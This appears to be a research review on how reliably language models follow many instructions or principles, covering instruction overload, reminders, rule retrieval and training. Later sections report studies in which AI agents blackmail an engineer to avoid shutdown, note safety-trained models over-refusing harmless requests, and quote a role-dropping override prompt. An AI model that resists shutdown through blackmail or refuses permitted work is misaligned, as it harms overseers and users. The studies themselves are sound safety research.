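According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfectly accurate up to a critical number of instructions, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the steepest losses at the start. With long lists, most errors were words left out altogether. Models were more likely to omit words from the last third of the list than from the first third, especially at 150 to 200 instructions. At the highest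 numbers of instructions, omissions were spread evenly across the list.

These limits were soon out of date. In 2026, Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at almost every length up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Some models also failed in new ways. With lists longer than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

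Including a word is an unusually easy instruction to follow, because the model only has to do it once. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still misses 50, which would matter if each were a safety rule.

### Do the failures look independent?

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used harder rules, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs or avoiding a letter of the alphabet. She gave 15 models between one and 12 rules at a time, and software checked every answer. GPT-5.5 again did best, but when given seven rules, it followed all of them in fewer than half of its answers. Twelve of the 15 models followed all their rules less than half the time with three rules or fewer.

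The average chance of following any one rule fell from about 72% with one rule to 41% with eight. Each added rule reduced that chance by about 8% (a factor of 0.922). So there was overload as well as compounding, though it was milder than in the New York clinics, where each extra reminder was associated with a 30% reduction.

Vasileva also measured how often two rules failed together within each model. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together, the average correlation across 601 pairs was 0.067. The most strongly linked pairs, at about 0.5, depended on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence counts. Multiplying the rates is therefore a reasonable approximation for these rules, as long as it uses the lower rate that applies to the longer list.

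Adding more rules reduced compliance most for rules that a model must keep track of throughout an answer, such as a word count, and least for rules that need a single decision, such as avoiding a particular word. If the same holds for principles, a model with a long list should follow "suggest a human expert" more reliably than "don't be overly agreeable", which applies to every sentence.

Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Having them check their own answers in a second pass raised GPT-5.5's limit from seven rules to eight but did not raise Claude Opus 4.7's.

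Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists by having five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules covered features such as the length and the closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table compares Claude Sonnet 5's results with what compounding alone would produce if the model had kept following each rule about 99.4% of the time, the rate implied by its result for ten rules.

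| Rules | Answers that followed every rule | Expected from compounding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

Assuming failures were independent, the model followed each rule 96.5% of the time when given 40 rules, so each rule failed more than five times as often as with ten. The other four models also produced almost no perfect answers at 80 rules. Performance collapsed in the same way with bullet points, plain text, prose and tables.

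Some of this decline may come from the task, since anyone would struggle to write a short essay with dozens of required and forbidden words. Kutomanov's own experiment avoided that problem by having GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, replace certain words in a meaningless text, where no rule could make another harder to satisfy. The share of correct replacements still fell as rules were added, reaching 95% at about 37 rules.

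In practice, rules often interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions at random. Models followed about 96% of instructions when given only one, but when given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% and GPT-5-mini followed 20%. In one answer, GPT-5-mini broke four instructions, including one to use only lower-case letters, by obeying another to write in JSON, a strict data format.

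Of the 231 pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. Anand and Chattaraj say that about 12% of the rest failed together more often than their separate failure rates predicted, although their confidence interval runs only from 4.6% to 11.6%. Vasileva had screened out incompatible rules, which may be why she found so little interference. When another model rewrote the list to group related instructions and state which should take priority in a conflict, the average share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not benefit.

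All these experiments used rules that software can check. In a result Kutomanov cites from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), 65.7% of answers followed all ten instructions when a language model judged them, but only 21.3% did when a program checked them. Studies of ethical principles mostly rely on model judges, so they could miss many of the failures caused by giving a model too many principles.

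### Long contexts and irrelevant text

Most research on long contexts tests whether models can find facts in them. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, and asked models about its entries. The models found almost every fact in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 67% and 87% of questions correctly, depending on the format of the text. No model invented a fact, but refusals became common as the context grew. When a question contained a false statement, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time in the shortest context and 79% in the longest.

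Models find a fact more easily when the question uses the same words as the text. Kutomanov describes the NoLiMa experiment, which removed this overlap. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models had less than half their accuracy on short texts. These models are now old, but the test resembles the tenant's case, in which the question and the principle share few words.

*@skills* (2026) cites one study in which longer inputs impaired reasoning even though the task stayed the same, and another in which irrelevant text distracted models even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore it.

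A standing instruction may be more robust than a fact buried in a document. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, a programming agent. A guidance file told the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular comment, which it never did without the file. It followed the instruction for 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and 64% when other guidance brought it to 500 lines, a difference that could be chance. Neither moving the instruction within the file nor adding a second file that contradicted it had a detectable effect.

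Five hundred lines is very short compared with half a million tokens, and McMillan tested only one simple instruction. Still, at that file size, the results give little support to the common advice to keep files short so that agents will comply.

### Instructions from many turns ago

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using instructions taken from real users, such as not using any pronouns. Another model judged whether each answer complied. When the user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions at the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The 63% figure exaggerates the effect of conversation length, because those conversations began with only one instruction to follow. But even once all three were in force,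 models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. But it then fell faster than it had at the start, so the earlier text may have had some effect.

McMillan found a similar decline within coding sessions. The odds that the agent added the comment fell by 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. In one task, compliance for one type of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth on, though another task showed no steady decline. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and noticed it during the analysis. In the career reflection study, Nepal and colleagues also found that the program departed further from its prompt as sessions went on.

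However, models don't always keep getting worse at following instructions as a conversation goes on. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models kept to key facts and instructions through a noisy conversation of up to 200 turns. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' departures from their goals levelled off, and that reminders lowered that level.

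### Does repeating the instruction help?

Repeating instructions often helps models a great deal. Kutomanov describes an experiment in which users added up to six formatting requirements over a 20-turn conversation. Repeating them all at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Evidently, the models could meet many of the requirements they had failed to follow, but had trouble finding them among the earlier messages.

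*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale, and the researchers measured how quickly the ratings drifted.

| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
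| Two sentences telling the model to remember its role | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had changed | 87% |

Sending reminders only when the ratings had drifted worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule, so monitoring seemed more useful for choosing the content of reminders than their timing. The 87% is probably too high, because the model that wrote those instructions could see the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success and could tailor the instructions to them.

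Developers already use reminders in products. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says the company may add a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 tells the model to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. Pydantic's *system reminders* describes a ready-made tool that repeats a sentence such as "Stay focused on the original request" at a chosen interval. The tool adds the sentence near the end of the context, which saves money because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text.

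Reminders can also annoy users. UX Magazine's *the long conversation problem* quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude kept turning into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. This is an anecdote, but a compliance score would miss the problem it describes. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate "memory agent" that developers can train to choose between giving a targeted reminder and staying silent.

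Clinicians, by contrast, were less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. One likely reason for the difference is that a repeated clinical reminder often concerns a decision the clinician has already made about that patient, whereas a reminder to a model restates a rule that applies to each new answer. The reminder also puts the rule close to where the model is writing.

The experiments are not a good test of whether repeated reminders become less effective within a single context. Leins and colleagues sent at most five per conversation and removed each one after the next reply. A developer who leaves every reminder in place might get a different result.

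Repetition cannot fix every failure either. In Shin's file-opening experiments, an instruction's content explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did. Removing the tools that let models take a shortcut raised compliance from 0% to 75%, much as hard stops raise compliance in hospitals.

### Guidance files for coding agents

Many programmers now give coding agents standing guidance in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads when it starts work. The file typically describes the project, its tools and its conventions. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

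*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AGENTS.md files help agents solve real programming problems. It gave four agents 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less well-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

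The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more. The model-written files raised the cost per task by 20% to 23%. Clinical trials show a similar gap between process and outcome measures.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports that context files made no measurable difference to whether code was correct in 288 runs with two leading agents. The agents mostly failed because they designed or connected the code badly, which knowing more about the project would not have prevented. The study could rule out only effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so a small benefit is possible.

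*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average near zero can also result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. A short instruction that prevents a common mistake, such as giving the right command for running a project's tests, could help more than it hurts. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers write the files themselves and include only what agents need and can't already find in the project's documentation.

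## Does it help to retrieve only the principles that apply?

A developer with hundreds of principles can have a program search for the few that apply to the current request and add only those to the prompt. This keeps the context short and leaves fewer rules to interfere with one another. The search then plays the same role as the trigger in a hospital system, and the model's behaviour depends on whether the search finds the right rule.

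### How a program finds a rule

The first step is to split the written guidance into pieces. In *Align on the Fly*, each article of law is one piece. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) split a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer into passages of about 400 tokens, each overlapping the next by 64 tokens.

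Splitting a policy into pieces for retrieval can separate a rule from its exceptions. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can apply a written policy, includes a policy with 32 rules. Eight decide the sample case, eight are distractors, six state exceptions and ten apply only under certain conditions. A program that retrieved a prohibition without its exception would mislead the model, even though the retrieved text was accurate.

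Next, the program compares the request's embedding, a list of numbers *q*, with each rule's embedding *r*, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *r*) ÷ (‖*q*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. The program then adds the text of the highest-scoring rules to the context. Engineers call the whole procedure retrieval-augmented generation.

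Suppose a user asks, "How do I get my girlfriend's texts to show up on my phone?" The store contains two rules, "Never help anyone monitor another adult without consent", which shares no words with the request, and "For phone settings, name each menu in order". Suppose also that each embedding has only two numbers, which measure how much a text concerns phones and how much it concerns privacy. If the request is (4, 1), the phone rule (3, 0) and the consent rule (1, 4), the request's cosine similarity is 0.97 with the phone rule and 0.47 with the consent rule. A program that retrieves only the top-scoring rule will supply the formatting advice, and the model may explain how to read someone else's messages.

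Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and would capture some of the connection between reading text messages and monitoring. But they measure whether two passages are about similar things, and a rule may apply because of a consequence the user doesn't mention or a fact the request leaves out, such as whether the girlfriend agreed.

One remedy is to list likely phrasings in advance. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system for clinical questions about ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome. Guidelines disagree about treating it with graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity. The system keeps a register of such disputes, with triggers in clinical and everyday language, so asking "can I exercise with ME/CFS" brings up both sides. People must again write the triggers by hand, a task familiar to hospital software teams.

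### Exam questions with the rule supplied

*Align on the Fly* tested 15 models from 2023 on five sets of multiple-choice questions. For two of the sets, GPT-4 wrote the questions from rules in the store, and people then removed the faulty questions. The last two columns summarise the published scores for all 15 models.

| Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval | Average gain in points, 15 models | Models that did worse |
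|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, generated from the rules | 84.4% | 94.7% | 8.3 | 0 |
| Law, from human-written exams | 57.2% | 62.3% | 3.3 | 2 |
| Professional ethics, generated from the rules | 96.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 | 0 |
| School lessons on morality | 84.6% | 86.4% | 0.6 | 6 |
| Everyday social norms | 56.1% | 56.6% | 3.7 | 2 |

The generated questions also allowed an oracle test, in which the model received the exact rules behind each question. This shows roughly what perfect retrieval would achieve. On the generated law questions, GPT-4 scored 97.8% with the oracle, a gain of 13.4 points. Retrieval produced a gain of 10.2 points, about three quarters of that, and the share was nearly the same on average across the 15 models.

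That share is probably too optimistic, because when somebody writes a question from a stored rule, the right rule is certain to be in the store and the question is likely to use some of its vocabulary. The gain on human-written law questions was less than half as large. Software also made the search easier by picking out any place name in a law question and limiting the search to national laws and those of that region.

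More retrieved text helped only up to a point. On the generated law questions, XuanYuan-70B, a large Chinese model, improved from 86.6% to 94.2% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 200 to 1,000. Its score then slipped to 93.4% at 2,000, presumably because the lower-ranked rules were less relevant.

These exam results show that a retrieved rule can help a model choose the right option. But a model that can identify the lawful option may still act differently when a user makes a request.

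### When the search returns another rule

In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested something closer to conduct. They used simulated conversations between an airline's customers and an AI agent, stopping each one before the agent acted. A small language model then decided whether the action could go ahead, needed more checks or should be blocked. The researchers had trained this model with the governing rule in its input, and at test time they changed only that rule.

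The score below, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each of the three decisions and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

| Rule in the input | Score |
|---|---|
| The rule that governs the case | 0.60 |
| The rule ranked first by the search | 0.58 |
| A random other rule | 0.32 |
| No rule | 0.21 |

The search ranked the governing rule first in only 7% of cases, and the rule's median rank was about 45th out of 122. An annotator judged that most of the other rules the search returned did not apply, yet the retrieved text helped almost as much as the right rule. The store also contained statements about particular bookings, so the retrieved text may have helped by bringing up relevant facts. The retrieved text was about twice as long as the random text, which could explain part of the difference between them.

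The test had only 85 cases from 15 tasks, and the confidence interval for retrieved rules compared with governing rules runs from 0.23 worse to 0.21 better. The score with no rule probably underestimates how an ordinary model would do, because this model had always seen a rule in training. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a mismatched rule did worse than no rule. The study is a good reason to test how retrieved rules affect decisions as well as how often the search finds the right rule, but it doesn't show that wrong rules are harmless.

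The search also found the governing rule more often for some decisions than others. It ranked the rule in the top five in half of the cases where the agent should have refused, in 5% of those that needed more checks, and in none of those where the agent should have gone ahead. An agent that relied on such a search might retrieve prohibitions more often than permissions and become too cautious.

Even a good selection may not improve on supplying everything. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested whether models could find breaches of company policy in five confidentiality agreements. It retrieved contract paragraphs relevant to the policy, rather than rules relevant to a case. Selection by GPT-4.1 usually beat selection by embeddings, but its best score, 42.5 out of 100, was no better than the 42.2 to 42.9 that models scored with the whole contract. The paper's own method, which adds formal logic to the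 language model, scored 73.7. The main difficulty was evidently applying the policy rather than finding the relevant paragraphs.

### Letting the model choose

Many agents now choose their own instructions from a library of skills, which are files that each describe how to do a particular kind of task. The agent first reads only each skill's name and a short description, then opens the full file if the skill seems relevant. Developers call this progressive disclosure.

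*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 34,198 skills from public projects and compared ways of searching them. A single embedding search put 47% of the right skills in the top five. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the searches itself, inspecting the results and trying new queries, the figure rose to 63%. It was 65.5% with a combination of search tools and 27% with keyword search alone. Keyword search may also miss many relevant skills in libraries such as the one described in *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which holds 216,938 skills and offers offline keyword search over their titles.

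Liu and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 84 tasks under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right skills, which it could load or ignore | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with distractors | 43.5% |
| The five best search results from the whole library | 40.1% |
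| The five best search results, with the right skills removed from the library | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Perfect selection added 20 points, while a realistic search added fewer than five, about a quarter of the possible gain. *Align on the Fly* had achieved three quarters of its possible gain. Perfect selection was unusually helpful in this test because people had written the right skills for these tasks, and some of those skills nearly spelled out the solution. Without the right skills available, two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than with no skills at all.

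The search was only part of the problem, because even when the right skills were the only ones available, Claude loaded all of them in just 49% of attempts. With distractors, this fell to 31%. Loading on demand therefore has the same problem that Eccles and colleagues found in general practices, where advice went unopened. But loading more skills is not enough, because Kimi loaded skills much more often than Claude and did no better when told to load them all.

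Selection gets harder as the library grows. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the precision of the skills agents used fell from 29.6% with five skills in the pool to 3.3% with 100. It also reports that skills steadied the agent's procedure in 65.7% of cases and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. McDonald similarly explained that reminders helped doctors do what they already meant to do.

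Requiring the model to choose a skill may help. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) compared several methods that begin by searching for 50 candidate skills. The most reliable practical method showed the model the candidates' names and descriptions and made it pick one. This worked better overall than letting the model decide whether to load any skill, though supplying the correct skill worked better still.

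Another improvement is to search for what the task will require rather than what matches the wording of the request. In *Imagine Before Acting* (2026), the model imagines the skills it will need, then searches for them. Across four test settings, ordinary retrieval changed the completion rate by −1.7 to +9.6 points compared with no skills, while retrieval with the imagining step raised it by 3.4 to 13.9 points. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system for AI agents similarly attaches each rule to the moment when it would have prevented a mistake.

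The benefit of loading skills on demand instead of all at once seems to depend on the model. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to return a code hidden in the right skill. With the full text of 50 skills in the context, the models succeeded 13% to 40% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% when they loaded one on demand. The full text of 100 skills did not fit. But with 20 skills, one of the three models did much better with everything loaded (68%) than with on-demand loading (38%).

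Nakasuji (2026), in *Skill Blocks*, ran a similar comparison on five benchmarks with a far stronger model, GPT-5.5, and detected no difference in the quality of results, although the tests could not rule one out. On-demand loading cut measured input by as much as 73% for large files. For a small file it could increase input, by 48% in one test where the prompt pressed the model to load sections before answering. So when a capable model has a moderate number of principles, retrieving only those that apply may do little to improve its behaviour.

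### Language models with clinical guidelines

Retrieved medical guidelines are a language model's closest equivalent to a clinical decision support system (CDSS). *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* describes an early study by Oniani and colleagues, which found that models followed guidelines significantly more often in simulated cases when a system added the guideline at inference time.

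Vollmer and colleagues put 50 questions about mouth cancer to five models, with and without the five best passages retrieved from the German guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which answers had used the guideline. Retrieval raised the average score by 0.64 points. Mistral Small 3.2 improved from 3.40 to 4.34, while GPT-5's improvement, from 4.18 to 4.48, was not statistically significant. The share of answers containing false or invented content fell from 42% to 4% overall, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5.

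These conditions favoured retrieval. The researchers took both the questions and the reference answers from the guideline, so the search covered text close to the expected answers. The human experts who rated the answers could tell which ones came with retrieval 98.5% of the time, and the researchers had checked Claude's scores against those experts. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.08 alone, 4.44 with retrieval and 4.96 when it received the correct section directly. The search usually included the correct section among its five passages, with a recall of 92%, yet retrieval achieved only about two fifths of the gain from supplying that section directly.

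Retrieving from a broader library can give worse results than no retrieval. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of a typical system on 200 questions. The system retrieved 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of them were relevant, about the same precision as the updated sepsis alerts, and for 31% of questions none were. Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers that experts judged factual from 68% to 62%. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

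The researchers then improved the search by having the model write out its reasoning first, basing the query on that reasoning, and removing irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgments. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 1,278 published clinical cases compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Typical retrieval | Improved retrieval |
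|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Better selection helped every model, but the strongest still did no better than it did without retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that such models already know most established medicine, so correct passages add little and irrelevant ones can still mislead. Their tests seldom involved newly changed guidelines or a hospital's own protocols, where a model's training can't be expected to help. The model's mistakes also affected the improved search. In one case, the model's initial reasoning favoured the wrong infection, so the search never returned evidence for the right one.

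Results elsewhere are also modest. *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes an eye-care system with access to guidelines. The system scored 0.627 for accuracy, about the same as GPT-5.4 without guidelines (0.634), and followed instructions less well than GPT-5.2. A review of dementia care, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, found one study of retrieval, in which retrieval made the answers more usable but no more accurate.

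### Outdated and mistaken rules

A search can return the right document and still mislead the model if the document is wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, points out that guidelines go out of date because revising them means convening many experts. In one of its examples, guideline-directed advice from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, missed a prescribing cascade, in which doctors treat one drug's side effect with another drug. The tool recommended more of the diuretic furosemide when the dose should have gone down.

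The opposite failure also occurs. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when guidance in the context conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may follow a flawed text or keep relying on its outdated knowledge. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) studied 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations and found that models did not fully adopt the changes even when given the new evidence. Updating the store of rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change, though it is much cheaper than retraining.

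Rules can be faulty from the start. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline policy that lets an agent offer compensation if a customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel". The airline meant to compensate anyone with a delayed flight. An agent that retrieves this rule and follows it literally will deny compensation to customers who complain but don't want to change or cancel. In the paper's system, the agent retrieves policy entries as the conversation develops, and a second agent revises the entries after a developer points out mistakes. This closed up to 82% of the gap between the agent's performance and what it achieved with corrections written by people.

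### The cost of a miss

If the search misses a principle, that principle has no effect on the answer, and nothing in the context shows that it is missing. A fixed prompt avoids this by including its principles every time, though the model may still fail to act on them.

Suppose a model follows a principle in a share *f* of relevant cases when it is one of many in a fixed prompt, a share *g* when the search retrieves it with only a few others, and a share *b* when it is absent. If the search finds it in a share *s* of those cases, retrieval is better than the fixed prompt when

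*s* > (*f* − *b*) ÷ (*g* − *b*)

If the three shares are 80%, 95% and 20%, the search must find the principle more than 80% of the time. Vollmer's search would meet that threshold, but Liu's best search would not. If the model instead follows the principle 70% of the time without seeing it, the search only needs to succeed more than 40% of the time. Retrieval is therefore more likely to help with principles that the model mostly follows anyway. The calculation counts every failure equally, so a developer should want a much more reliable search for a rule against a rare but serious harm.

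The share *b* can also fall when a search returns irrelevant material. Kim and colleagues looked at essential facts for which the search had found no support. Llama-3.1-8B included 46.7% of these facts when it answered without retrieval, but 39.4% when it was given the irrelevant passages. GPT-4o's share fell less, from 58.1% to 56.4%.

A developer can reduce the risk by retrieving a whole category of rules instead of a single clause. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes safety rules grouped by type of hazard, such as violent crime. The researchers used the rules for one category at a time because the full text might impair some open models' reasoning. A program is less likely to pick the wrong category than the wrong clause, though a request that belongs to two categories could still cause problems.

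Another compromise is to keep the most important principles in the fixed prompt and retrieve the rest. Nakasuji tested a method like this, which kept a permanent core and a short summary of every other section in the prompt, and loaded the full text on request. The agent could therefore still see a summary of any section it failed to load. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, this method used about 40% less input than loading everything, with no detectable loss of quality. But the sections contained instructions for completing tasks, and an agent that skips one will often fail in a way it can notice, whereas an agent that misses a principle about consent may complete the task without any sign of a problem.

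## What does training do that a prompt cannot, and the reverse?

Training changes the weights, so its effect doesn't depend on text in the context. If a search fails to retrieve a principle, the model may still act on it if training has made that behaviour likely. But a developer must train the model again to change the principle, and nobody can read it in the weights.

### From written principles to weights

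In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model first wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it. The developers then trained the model on the revisions. In a later stage, a second model compared answers.

With deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, OpenAI taught models the content of safety rules. A model first reasoned about a request with the relevant rules in its prompt. OpenAI then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the rules in the prompt.

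Context distillation is now a general technique for training a model to answer as if it had a prompt it no longer sees. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026)'s description, the same model acts as a teacher that has the prompt and a student that doesn't, and training makes the student's answers resemble the teacher's. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student learns from answers it wrote itself, which worked better than learning from the teacher's answers. The experiments included system prompts for medical questions and for safety.

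Training can teach a model to follow a guideline that is no longer in its prompt, but the model may apply it less precisely. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models on answers written under a safety guideline, then tested them without it. They handled harmful requests much more safely than before, but refused more harmless ones. In one case, the model's reasoning identified that the people involved had consented and concluded that it could answer, but the model still refused. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the trained model could still bypass its safeguards.

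### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that sets out the values and behaviour the company intends. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on how to make such training carry over to new situations. The tests are fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

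Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios lowered this only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for instance to be open about uncertainty and follow established rules, and removed the instruction before training. These examples explained the ethical reasons for the choice as well as showing it, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

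The most efficient training data resembled the test much less. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The quality of the training therefore depended on how well Claude could apply a principle in its prompt.

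Kutasov's team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts.

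The training only partly worked. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and a low rate of misbehaviour in a few invented scenarios doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### Principles from the start of pretraining

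Most developers introduce principles after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether introducing principles from the beginning helps.

The researchers used a constitution of 35 articles, covering subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm. A language model read part of each selected document and wrote a first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles. The researchers inserted these reflections into about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text.

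The team then pretrained five models with 3 billion parameters (weights) on 500 billion tokens. One model saw the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the last stage (midtraining), and a third in both. The other two, used for comparison, never saw them. All five then had the same post-training on conversations that expressed the constitution's values.

The main test had 678 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of which was consistent with the constitution. The models answered without access to the constitution. The model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the consistent option 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary model. Midtraining alone had little effect on this test. On moral dilemmas unlike the training material, early reflections reduced risky choices by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, while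 midtraining alone brought no improvement.

Midtraining matched or beat adding reflections throughout pretraining on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

The benefit of early exposure also depended on post-training. Before post-training, the model with early reflections scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the matching post-training conversations with ordinary ones, most of the advantage on moral dilemmas disappeared. Apparently, pretraining made the values available and post-training connected them to the assistant.

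These models are small, and the results may not hold for large ones. The gain on moral dilemmas was only about 2 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens. The gain may therefore grow with scale, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The test also measures preferences rather than actions. Because the models usually picked whichever option came first, the researchers presented the options in four different orders and inferred the models' choices from the probabilities they gave each option.

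Late training may still be able to instil values, given Anthropic's results. Kutasov's documents also came after pretraining, yet blackmail fell by more than two thirds. Anthropic used larger models than Minder, and different tests. It also trained on whole documents that explained a character and its reasons, whereas Minder's midtraining taught the model only to produce short reflections. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) added documents about compassion after the main pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B. It suggests that mixing them in throughout pretraining might have worked better, but did not test this.

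### The same principles, trained in and prompted

Few experiments directly compare training with prompting. On ordinary questions, the two can work about equally well. After Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on its own revised answers, the model did about as well without the principles in its prompt as it had with them before training.

The difference between training and prompting is larger when a user pushes against the principles. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one and one devoted to human flourishing. Each constitution had about ten first-person statements. The researchers gave each character to three small open models in two ways, through a system prompt and through training.

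To train a character, the researchers had a larger model answer with the constitution in its context, then trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. The small model then wrote about its character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts. In the test, users added instructions, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its "real identity". A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer.

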